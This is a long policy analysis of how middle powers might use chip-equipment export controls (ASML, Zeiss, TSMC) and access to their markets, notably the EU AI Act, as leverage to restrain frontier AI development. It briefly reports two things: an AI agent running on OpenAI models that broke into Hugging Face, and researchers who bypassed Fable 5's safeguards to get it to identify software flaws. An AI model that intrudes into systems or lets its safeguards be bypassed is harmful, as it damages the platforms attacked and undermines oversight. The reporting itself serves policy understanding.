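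The same drafter said the whole plan depends on deep agreement among middle powers about the risks, including permanent domination by one or two states, because governments with shallower motives would be easy to tempt away. None of the texts middle powers have signed since 2024 penalizes outsiders.

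## Leverage over the chip supply chain

A coalition that wants to penalise outsiders needs to withhold something they cannot buy elsewhere. Making AI chips requires several such products, most of them from middle powers. The best known is ASML's lithography machine, which prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

### From design to data centre

American companies such as Nvidia and Google design most AI processors, largely with American software. A factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan, then builds the circuits in layers on silicon discs called wafers. For each of the finest layers, a Japanese machine spreads a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist over the wafer, an ASML machine projects the circuit pattern onto it, and other tools etch the pattern into the material below. TSMC packages the finished processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly South Korean,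 and assemblers fit the packages into servers for data centres.

| Scarce step | State | Main suppliers | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | United States | Nvidia, Google; Synopsys, Cadence | Huawei and Chinese software firms, inside China |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | ASML | None on sale |
| Optics and lasers for those machines | Germany | Carl Zeiss SMT; Trumpf | None ready |
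| Photoresist, coating machines, inspection of pattern masks | Japan | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo; Tokyo Electron; Lasertec | Very few for EUV work |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Micron (United States) |
| Manufacture and packaging | Taiwan | TSMC | Samsung, Intel |

Some dependencies get much less attention. For example, Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon that China uses, although China is the largest source of the raw material (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). The United States has chokepoints in design software and etching tools, which is one reason it could also put pressure on middle powers.

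### What EUV machines do, and China's attempts to copy them

Lithography is a little like projecting a slide, except that the optics shrink the picture. The finest line a machine can print in one exposure is about

*k* × *λ* / *NA*

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and *k* is a factor that engineers can reduce to about 0.25 at best. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and reach an *NA* of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so with an *NA* of 0.33 the limit falls to about 10 nanometres.

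A factory can print finer lines with DUV by splitting one pattern over several exposures. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC produces AI processors for Huawei this way. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, so the factory makes fewer working chips at a higher cost.

EUV light is very hard to make and handle. In ASML's machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, striking each one twice and turning it into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of it, and ten reflections leave less than 3%.

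A rival would need far more than ASML's designs to build the same machines. ASML buys from 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025, and many of the most specialised parts each come from a single firm. Zeiss, for example, supplies all the optics under an exclusive arrangement. ASML worked on the technology for about two decades before chipmakers used it for mass production in 2019.

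China is trying to build its own EUV lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that Washington believed one of the company's EUV machines might be running in China. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*), and nobody has published evidence for the claim. American policy this year suggests that Chinese factories still need Dutch equipment. Congress is considering a bill to cut off the servicing of older DUV machines in China, which would achieve little if Chinese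 chipmakers could manage without them.

### Dutch licences and American requests

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of one EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker. American officials, including Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, pressed the government to stop the sale. The licence ran out in 2019 and the government did not renew it. No EUV machine has legally gone to China since.

The next step also followed American pressure. The United States restricted chip technology for China in October 2022 and wanted the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. That December, Dutch MPs asked whether the cabinet had already agreed. The Dutch government replied that it could not discuss confidential talks and was not then considering a change of policy. Three months later it announced a licence requirement for the most advanced DUV machines, which took effect in September 2023. A year after that, it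 added two older models. The United States had already been controlling sales of those two, so the change returned the decision on those sales to the Dutch government.

The cabinet also had its own reasons. In December 2022 it said it aimed to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses (such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction), avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The Government of the Netherlands later repeated these aims to parliament. But the timing tracked Washington's, and it is hard to believe that the Netherlands would have gone as far alone.

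In 2026 the Netherlands began to resist. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment before the United States imposed its own restrictions on their exports, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Officials would by default refuse every licence application for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including applications to maintain machines that ASML has already delivered.

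Sjoerdsma (2026), the Dutch foreign trade minister, told parliament in May that each country is responsible for its own export rules. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that by November he was saying in a debate that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Supporters of the US bill hope to attach it to the annual defence bill this month. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also raised concerns about the bill, and *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (The Star, 2026) sums up the European position in its headline as "agreed not imposed".

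The Dutch government will stand up to the United States over ASML to defend the company's right to sell. Using the same export licences for AI restraint would instead reduce ASML's sales, including those to friendlier customers.

In his answers, Sjoerdsma also described the legal principles a coalition would have to work with. Dutch controls are supposed to be neutral between countries and based on national security, with each application judged on its merits. He added that export control is not an export ban. A blanket refusal to supply American and Chinese AI would be hard to reconcile with these principles. A rule based on use would fit them better. The government might, for instance, refuse a licence to any factory, in any country, that makes processors for data centres closed to inspectors. The term "unwanted end use" is broad enough to cover this if ministers believed that uncontrolled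 AI threatened national security.

### How soon a refusal would slow American compute

A refusal could cover only new machines, or also the parts and engineers that keep existing machines running. Neither would affect the chips already in data centres. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how quickly each measure would work, but ASML's figures allow a rough one.

ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024. Adding the figures from earlier annual reports brings the total since 2018 to about 300, nearly all of which should still be working. Sales in 2025 therefore increased the number of machines in use worldwide by a little under a fifth. ASML expected much higher EUV revenue in 2026, and EUV machines made up two-thirds of its lithography system revenue in the first quarter of that year, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

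Making AI processors takes few EUV lithography machines. ASML's newest standard model can expose 230 wafers an hour. At 60% of that rate, it would make about 1.2 million exposures a year. An advanced wafer needs roughly 20 EUV exposures, so one machine can handle about 60,000 wafers a year. Suppose each wafer yields 40 working large dies (separate pieces of silicon) and each processor uses two. One machine could then print the main dies for 1.2 million processors a year, and ten could print enough for 12 million, which is probably the right order of magnitude for the industry's yearly output.

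Memory production requires additional machines, and older machines are slower, so AI chips might occupy 20 to 30 machines, or up to 10% of the fleet. The number could easily be twice that, because factories rarely run as smoothly as this estimate assumes. Most of the remaining machines print chips for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. If ASML stopped deliveries, chipmakers could keep raising AI output by diverting capacity from those products, since AI companies would pay more for it.

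Let *a* be the share of EUV capacity that AI chips use now and *m* the largest share they could take. Let *g* be the factor by which AI's use of wafers grows each year, and assume that growth continues for half a year anyway while factories finish installing machines they have already received. The number of years before the freeze starts to bind is then about

0.5 + ln(*m*/*a*) / ln *g*

The table sets *m* at 50%. For a refusal that includes servicing, it assumes the fleet runs normally for six months on spare parts and then loses half its remaining capacity each year, with AI still taking up to half of what is left.

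| AI's share of EUV capacity now | Yearly growth in AI wafers | New machines stop | Servicing stops too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 times | 4.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 10% | 2 times | 2.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 20% | 1.5 times | 2.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 20% | 2 times | 1.8 years | 0.9 years |

On these assumptions, refusing to supply new machines would take roughly two to four and a half years to have a significant effect, and refusing to service existing ones as well would shorten that to one to two years. The decay rate is the least certain assumption. EUV machines are more delicate than DUV machines, so they might fail sooner, but chipmakers would also strip some machines for parts to keep others running. They would presumably save the best machines for AI chips, so buyers of phones and laptops would be affected first.

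A ban on servicing would also have to cover upgrades. The current EUV model exposes 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous one, and ASML carried out many upgrades in customers' factories in 2025. If a coalition banned only new machines, upgrades could keep making the existing ones faster.

Even once the freeze limits chip output, compute would keep growing for a while. If the world's stock of AI chips has been doubling every year and output then stays flat, the stock still grows by 50% in the next year, 33% in the year after and 25% in the third. Chip designers would also keep getting more computation out of each wafer. Only a fall in output, from lost servicing or a cut further down the chain, would stop growth quickly.

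Installed chips would keep working for years, and most of them are in the United States. A company that couldn't get new ones could still run a larger experiment by moving chips from serving customers to training. Refusing to supply chips is therefore better suited to slowing a race expected to last into the 2030s, and is a poor way to stop a project that is close to finishing.

Taiwan and South Korea could disrupt the American chip supply fastest. If TSMC stopped shipping AI processors, or SK Hynix and Samsung stopped shipping memory, American data centres would run short within months, once stocks ran out. TSMC's factories in Arizona, Samsung's in Texas and Micron's memory production would reduce the shortage but couldn't quickly replace the lost supply. However, the Taiwanese and South Korean governments also have the strongest reasons not to act, because Taiwan relies on American weapons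 to deter a Chinese invasion and South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops.

### A different effect on China

China is already denied EUV machines, so a coalition's refusal to supply them would not take away anything it has now. The coalition could still restrict China's supply of DUV machines. ASML reports that customers in China accounted for 29.1% of its total sales in 2025, and it expects about 20% in 2026. IO+ gives 33% for 2025, which probably covers machines but not servicing.

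A ban on selling new DUV machines to China would work slowly, because the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion, IO+ reports. Withholding ASML's maintenance would work much faster. According to the same report, the share of working chips that Chinese factories produce would fall within 12 to 18 months. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) compares the possible disruption to the shortage that carmakers suffered in 2025 when China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips.

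The timing therefore looks fairly similar for the two countries, at one to two years for servicing and longer for new machines, but the effects look unequal. China is the only great power that has spent years preparing for a cutoff, and a lasting cutoff of both countries would hurt the United States, the current leader, more. If the Shenzhen project succeeded around 2030, China would have its own EUV machines just as American companies ran out of room to expand, as Washington would quickly point out.

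Withholding supplies only from China would avoid that problem, but it would defeat the purpose by restraining one side of the race and helping the other. The United States already wants such a restriction. A coalition that adopted the MATCH Act's demands in the name of AI safety would reasonably appear to be siding with the United States.

### American parts and American rules

The light source in ASML's EUV machines comes from Cymer, a San Diego firm that ASML bought in 2013. US export law can apply to the machines because they use American parts and know-how. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, the Commerce Department can claim authority over goods made abroad if certain American technology or software was used to make them. Separate rules cover foreign goods that contain American parts. ASML therefore needs American as well as Dutch licences for some sales. The United States also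 limits how far Americans may help factories in China that make advanced chips.

These laws let Washington forbid a sale but not order a Dutch company to make one, so they would not by themselves defeat a Dutch refusal. The United States could respond by withholding the light source, but then ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone, including TSMC, on which American AI companies depend. This would be a self-defeating way to restore the supply of machines, though it might still work as a threat against the Dutch economy.

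American law would be a bigger obstacle if the coalition wanted to offer China a reward. The obvious reward would be access to EUV machines in return for joining a treaty and admitting inspectors. The Netherlands cannot promise that, because the United States could block the sale and almost certainly would. Dutch leverage over China is therefore limited to maintaining the existing export ban and perhaps tightening it, which gives China little reason to make concessions.

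The Dutch government might also struggle to stop ASML from servicing machines in the United States. The company has staff and facilities in Arizona, Oregon, Texas and several other American states. If the Dutch government ordered it to stop maintaining machines there, American officials might order its local subsidiary to continue with the parts it had. Courts would have to decide which order applied, and chip production could continue for some time while they did.

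### Customers, stockpiles and partners

Most EUV machines never go to the United States, so the Netherlands could not slow American AI companies just by stopping exports there. In 2025 customers in Taiwan accounted for 25.5% of ASML's sales and customers in South Korea for 25.0%. With China, the total was about 80%, leaving a fifth for all other countries, including the United States. American AI companies get their chips mainly from Taiwanese and Korean factories. To slow them, the Netherlands would have to block exports to other middle powers, or allow exports only if those countries limited what they made for American customers.

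Losing Taiwan and South Korea as markets would have cost ASML about €16.5 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales in 2025. IO+ reports that the company's finance chief expected a full servicing ban in China to cut revenue by 14 to 15%. ASML's largest customer accounted for 23.9% of sales, and its two largest together for 38.0%. The company also had €38.8 billion in unfilled orders at the end of 2025, and the buyers would want compensation.

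The Dutch government has limited power over ASML, the country's most valuable company. When ASML hinted in 2024 that it might expand abroad, ministers promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven to keep it in the Netherlands.

If the coalition announced its threat in advance, companies could weaken it by stockpiling, but some goods are easier to stockpile than others. Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can build, so chipmakers could not rush to buy hundreds more. They could hoard spare parts, and American companies could hoard finished chips. The schedule of penalties proposed for the agreement against superintelligence would be published years ahead, which would give them plenty of time to do both.

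Several states would have to act together, and for different reasons:

- Germany could stop EUV production without the Netherlands. ASML's report admits that if Zeiss ended its supply, ASML would effectively be unable to do business. Berlin could equally refuse to join a Dutch embargo and press The Hague to lift it.
- Japan's Nikon and Canon make DUV machines. If ASML stopped selling or servicing its own in China, they could pick up some of the orders unless Tokyo stopped them too.
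- Taiwan and South Korea would have to enforce any limits on what their factories make, and that might require inspectors inside TSMC and Samsung.

The EU could help less than its size suggests. According to a paper from the Government of the Netherlands, the Union lacked a legal basis for imposing uniform export controls outside the international export-control regimes. Those regimes work by consensus, so a single member can block a change that all 27 EU states want. The Netherlands, Spain and Lithuania had adopted national controls instead. A European refusal would probably also have to begin with individual member states.

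A state that uses this leverage also risks losing it. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and Liu describes how South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. Replacing an EUV machine would take much longer than replacing a chemical, but the United States is already funding alternatives. In December 2025, the Commerce Department agreed to put up to $150 million into xLight, a start-up working on a new kind of EUV light source. A Dutch refusal to supply EUV machines would make this modest programme urgent, and the United States has far more to spend than the Shenzhen laboratory's backers did when they started.

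Refusing to supply new machines would take years to affect American compute, so a coalition would have to start in about 2027 to have an effect by 2030. But the sooner it acted, the more time the United States and China would have to find replacements.

### Pax Silica

The countries that hold these chokepoints have recently joined an American group instead of forming their own. The Trump administration launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate the supply of chips, minerals, energy and AI among friendly states and reduce their reliance on China. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia were early members. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until 23 June 2026, when it could join alongside European partners. The EU signed that week too, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) promises more secure supply chains and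 new opportunities for European business.

France had objected first. According to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, it called the pact an attempt to colonise Europe and thought it contradicted the EU's own talk of technological sovereignty. The Dutch had more practical motives. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026) lists economic security, jobs, AI financing and the country's leading role in chips. Gore-Langton adds that the cabinet hoped to look like a reliable partner while it lobbied against the MATCH Act.

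By September the group had 24 signatories, including every state in the table above except Taiwan, which attended the launch as a guest. The *Pax Silica Declaration* imposes no legal duties on members. Paulic's *EU member states set to authorise Commission* quotes the understanding that the declaration is "not legally binding" and leaves the EU's regulatory autonomy intact. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* reads it as a signal to the rest of the world that introduces no new chip policy.

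On paper, then, a member could still refuse an export licence for reasons of AI safety, but the text would make this awkward. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the full version, in which the members say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology and want to reduce "coercive dependencies". The drafters evidently had China in mind, but an American diplomat could quote both phrases to a Dutch minister who was withholding spare parts from a factory in Arizona.

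Washington may want to tighten the commitment. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, saying that a country cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The immediate target was an AI organisation that China had launched in July and Kazakhstan had joined. But the draft does not name China, so its wording could also cover a treaty among middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the letter had been sent.

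It was intended for the 35 countries that signed a separate American statement on AI in June. The version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs commits them to support "pro-innovation regulation". Mandatory testing might fit that description, but a cap on training almost certainly would not.

Membership in Pax Silica has not stopped governments from asking for controls on AI. The leaders of at least eight countries listed as members in June by The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) signed the September Call, including those of Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore. But in the Call they asked companies for tests and did not withhold anything. No member has yet tested how Washington would react to making chip equipment supplies conditional on a treaty.

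### What governments have threatened so far

No government appears to have offered or threatened to use its place in the chip supply chain to restrain frontier AI. The Netherlands has signed both the September Call and the Paris Call, but neither commits it to refuse any licences. Academics and campaigners discuss the idea more freely. Liu writes that a state could use ASML's machines as a "weapon" to cut a country off from advanced AI chips, though she would rather middle powers used their strengths to build trusted partnerships.

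The closest thing to an official threat concerns trade. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays a Reuters report on what the Dutch government will do if the MATCH Act becomes law. It will ask Washington not to enforce the act and work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly through countermeasures. These would be meant to protect ASML's business in China, and neither the measures nor their targets are public.

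Brookings argues that middle powers should not use their hardware to apply pressure at all, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. That seems right about an embargo, but attaching conditions to licences would be less hostile. For example, a licence could require any factory that buys or services an EUV machine to report how many AI processors it makes and who receives them. Chipmakers already keep such records. The Dutch could start with a voluntary trial, and the figures would help the United States and China check each other's promises if they ever wanted to.

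## Leverage through access to markets

Only a few states are part of the chip supply chain, but every state controls what companies may sell on its territory. A Korean carmaker that sells cars in France has to meet European safety standards wherever it builds them, and a government can set conditions for AI models in the same way. The agreement against superintelligence would also restrict AI sales, but as a penalty on governments outside the agreement. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets conditions for companies, which can comply whether or not the US and Chinese governments agree with them.

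### The AI Act's rules for the largest models

Under the AI Act, any company that places a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes no exception for companies based elsewhere.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that figure, so today's frontier models are almost certainly above the threshold. It is ten times the level at which Miotti's draft treaty would ban training, but under the Act a company that crosses it may carry on. It then has to:

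- notify the Commission within two weeks;
- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model against theft.

A voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts describes how to do all this. A company that signs its safety chapter promises to report an incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. It also sets its own limits for acceptable risk and promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the risks stay within them. This second promise is closer to a commitment to halt than anything in the Paris Call.

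The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three steps now open to the Commission's AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model (with access to the source code if necessary), and order a company to fix a problem or, in the most extreme case, to withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information, but Article 101 of the Act sets the same 3% for that.

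The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the duties for frontier models or their enforcement date, although a group of European companies including ASML and Mistral had asked in 2025 for a two-year pause on both sets of rules.

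The amendment also gave the AI Office more power over products that a company builds on its own model, such as chatbots. Officials can now enter and seal the company's premises in the EU, and a company that defies them can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. But most frontier developers train their models in the United States, where EU officials have no right of entry.

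### Who signed the code, and what Brussels has done

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must show by other means that they comply, and Christoph notes that they can expect more requests for information. That may explain why Google signed the code but later stayed out of the Paris Call, which was not backed by any law.

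The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than thirty recipients and a parallel set of questions about copyright and transparency.

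The European Commission has since taken a tougher public position. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Asked about such incidents in September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). No fine or recall under these rules had become public by early December.

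The Hugging Face case also showed how much the regulator depends on what companies choose to tell it. According to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office is also small, with 145 staff, including 34 working on compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

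### Do large markets export their rules?

The main argument for this kind of leverage is the Brussels effect, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named in 2012. A large market with strict rules and capable regulators can set the standard for the whole world if sellers cannot escape the rules by moving, and if making a separate version for each market costs more than it saves. The first condition holds for AI because European customers stay in Europe wherever the developer goes, but the second is doubtful.

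When the EU required a common charging port, Apple put it on new iPhones everywhere, because making two designs would have been inconvenient. But Apple at first allowed rival app stores only in the EU, where the law required it to, because it could use software to check where customers lived.

AI models are a mixture of the two. A frontier training run costs so much that companies are unlikely to do a second one for Europe, and a company that tests its model for the European Commission learns the same facts about the model it sells elsewhere. Filters and features are much easier to vary by country. Testing rules should therefore have effects well beyond Europe, while limits on products may affect only the versions sold there. A ban on selling models above a certain size would have the least effect outside Europe, because a company could sell Europeans an older model and keep training larger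 ones.

Some companies have already withheld or delayed AI products in Europe. In 2024 Meta excluded European companies from the licence for its Llama models that handle images, blaming unpredictable regulation. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the EU more than two months after its American launch. Disputes over privacy and competition law explain many of these delays better than safety testing does. No developer appears to have publicly cited the systemic-risk duties as a reason for keeping a frontier model out of Europe, although the Commission would not say in September which model versions were available there.

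Pressure from the US government is the other obstacle. The American mission to the EU objected to the code in 2025, while the experts were still drafting it. This summer the Commission announced an 890 million euro fine on Google under a different law, and Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". So far the pressure has not removed the duties on frontier models, but it could make officials reluctant to impose the first fine for breaching them. If they never impose one, companies will have less reason to take the duties seriously.

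### Models that never go on sale

A company can use a model in-house before selling it, or without ever selling it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Two months is a short delay for customers, but it matters more if the company is using the model to build its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that internal models often run with fewer safeguards and with access to the company's own code and servers.

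Pistillo says it is unsettled whether the Act covers such use, but finds several arguments that it does. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use in the Union". A recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into such a system. If an American company gave its engineers in Dublin an unreleased coding agent, the agent and the model inside it might both fall under the Act.

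Under the same recital, the Act appears not to cover models used in purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release. If the engineers, computers and results all stayed in California, it is hard to see what the EU could regulate.

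Kwon and Casper find that the duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life. But a company must provide the detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market, and it decides for itself which later changes are big enough to need a new assessment. The requirements in two American states go further, at least as written.

| Law | Covers internal use? | What the company must provide about it | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
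|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Disputed | Mainly a general safety framework | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Quarterly summaries | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Quarterly summaries | 72 hours |

Neither state has an independent way to check the summaries, and Kwon and Casper point out that both laws leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Still, California has an advantage because many of the developers are based there, while a foreign regulator first has to find some connection to its own territory.

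### What leaving Europe would cost

The value of a developer's European sales limits what the EU can demand in exchange for market access. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's revenue at $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Sacra gives no regional breakdown, so any figure for the European share is a guess based on older technology companies. Alphabet earned about 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Meta earned about 23% in Europe, including countries outside the EU. For Anthropic, an EU share of 10 to 20% seems reasonable.

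A developer that left would not lose all of that revenue, because computing capacity is scarce and it could sell some of the freed capacity to customers elsewhere. The last column assumes that these sales replace half the lost revenue.

| EU share of revenue | Revenue lost per year | Loss after reselling capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.8 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 15% | $10.2 billion | $5.1 billion |
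| 20% | $13.6 billion | $6.8 billion |

The largest possible fine, at 3% of the same revenue, would be about $2 billion. Leaving would cost more than that in every row, and complying should cost much less. Even 1,000 extra safety staff at $500,000 each would cost $0.5 billion a year. A developer in this position has good reason to do the tests and stay.

Sacra values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. If halting frontier development erased just a tenth of that, the loss would be $150 billion, or almost 15 years of the European revenue in the middle row. The company would do better to leave Europe than to halt, unless its competitors had to halt too.

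Losing a leading model would hurt Europe too, because businesses that had built their software on it would have to replace it. A threat to recall such a model is therefore believable only after a serious breach.

The EU has the least leverage over developers that earn little there. The EU's AI Act can still apply to Chinese companies that publish their model weights, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European office, and a recall does not delete downloaded copies.

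### The same terms in more countries

The EU produces about 18% of the world's output. If the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore adopted the same terms, the combined share would be 31%. Assuming that AI spending follows output, the revenue at stake in the middle row would grow from about $10 billion to $17 billion a year. The larger sum would be a stronger reason to accept tests, but still far too small to secure a halt.

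The practical gains might matter more. Regulators in seven markets could share evaluators and divide up the work, which would help an office with 38 safety staff. A developer could prepare one set of test results for all of them if each government agreed to accept it. If the governments wrote slightly different tests, companies would have a better excuse for launching late.

Coalition members could also require any company that sells a frontier model in their markets to report on its unreleased models and let evaluators test them. This duty would fall on the seller, so it would cover work in California that the AI Act probably misses. American regulators do something similar with medicines. They inspect factories in India and China, and can keep out drugs from a factory that refuses to admit them.

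The same laws could include a cap on training that would take effect only once the United States and China also accepted it. Until then, members would ask companies only for tests and information, which most of the leading American developers have already agreed to provide in Europe. Market access would give members no leverage over a laboratory that sold nothing in their markets, such as a military one.

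## Retaliation, dependence and the rival strategies

Europe can close its market to an American AI model, but the United States can withdraw the model first. Most of the likely coalition members buy their frontier AI from American companies, many rely on American military protection, and nearly all need minerals refined in China. Before signing early, a government has to consider what the great powers could do to it and whether another strategy would bring more benefit with less risk.

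### What the great powers can withhold

The United States and China have both used other countries' economic or military dependence on them as leverage in recent years, though mostly in disputes unrelated to AI.

| Pressure | Recent example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from two Anthropic models | Other companies sell similar models |
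| Chips | A US rule of January 2025 would have capped AI chip exports to most countries, including Poland and Switzerland; the Trump administration dropped it that May | American chipmakers lose sales |
| Tariffs | In January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland | Higher prices at home, and countermeasures |
| Security | In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week | Allies buy American weapons and host American bases |
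| Minerals | In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals | Buyers find other sources, but slowly |

The closest parallel to signing early is probably Australia's call in 2020 for an independent international inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Within weeks China imposed an 80.5% tariff on Australian barley, officially for dumping, and later restricted wine, coal and other goods. It did not restrict iron ore because Chinese steel mills could not easily replace it. Australia did not withdraw its request, barley farmers found other buyers, and China lifted the tariff in 2023. A coalition should expect a great power to retaliate just as selectively, withholding whatever it can most easily do without.

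The American reaction would also depend on what the coalition signed. A treaty that required tests before release would resemble Washington's own policy, since an executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily submit models for testing for up to 30 days before release. American officials could still dislike foreign testers but would find it awkward to call testing itself hostile. They would have a much better excuse to retaliate against a treaty that embargoed American companies until they halted frontier training.

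### The June 2026 model withdrawal

On 2 June, the day of the executive order, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to European organisations. The programme lets defenders use Mythos, a model that is unusually good at hacking, to find flaws in their own systems. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among the new users. A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners and Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, to the public.

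The US government's order arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, with no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because the company had no reliable way to check nationality, it switched off both models for everybody.

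The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. That makes the order look hasty, although Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product.

European leaders met Trump and the heads of several AI companies at the G7 summit that month. They did not discuss the order and settled nothing, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. On 26 June the government let over 100 select American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models came back on 1 July, though Anthropic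 was still working with the government on when its international partners would regain access to Mythos 5.

The episode is evidence of what the United States can do, but not of what it would do to a signatory, because it was not punishing anyone for signing a treaty. It can cut off allies within hours, without a hearing, and it put American users first when it relented. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that such bans shut out foreign AI safety institutes. Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If a coalition's testing depended on access to American models, a single order could therefore cut off its evaluators along with everyone else.

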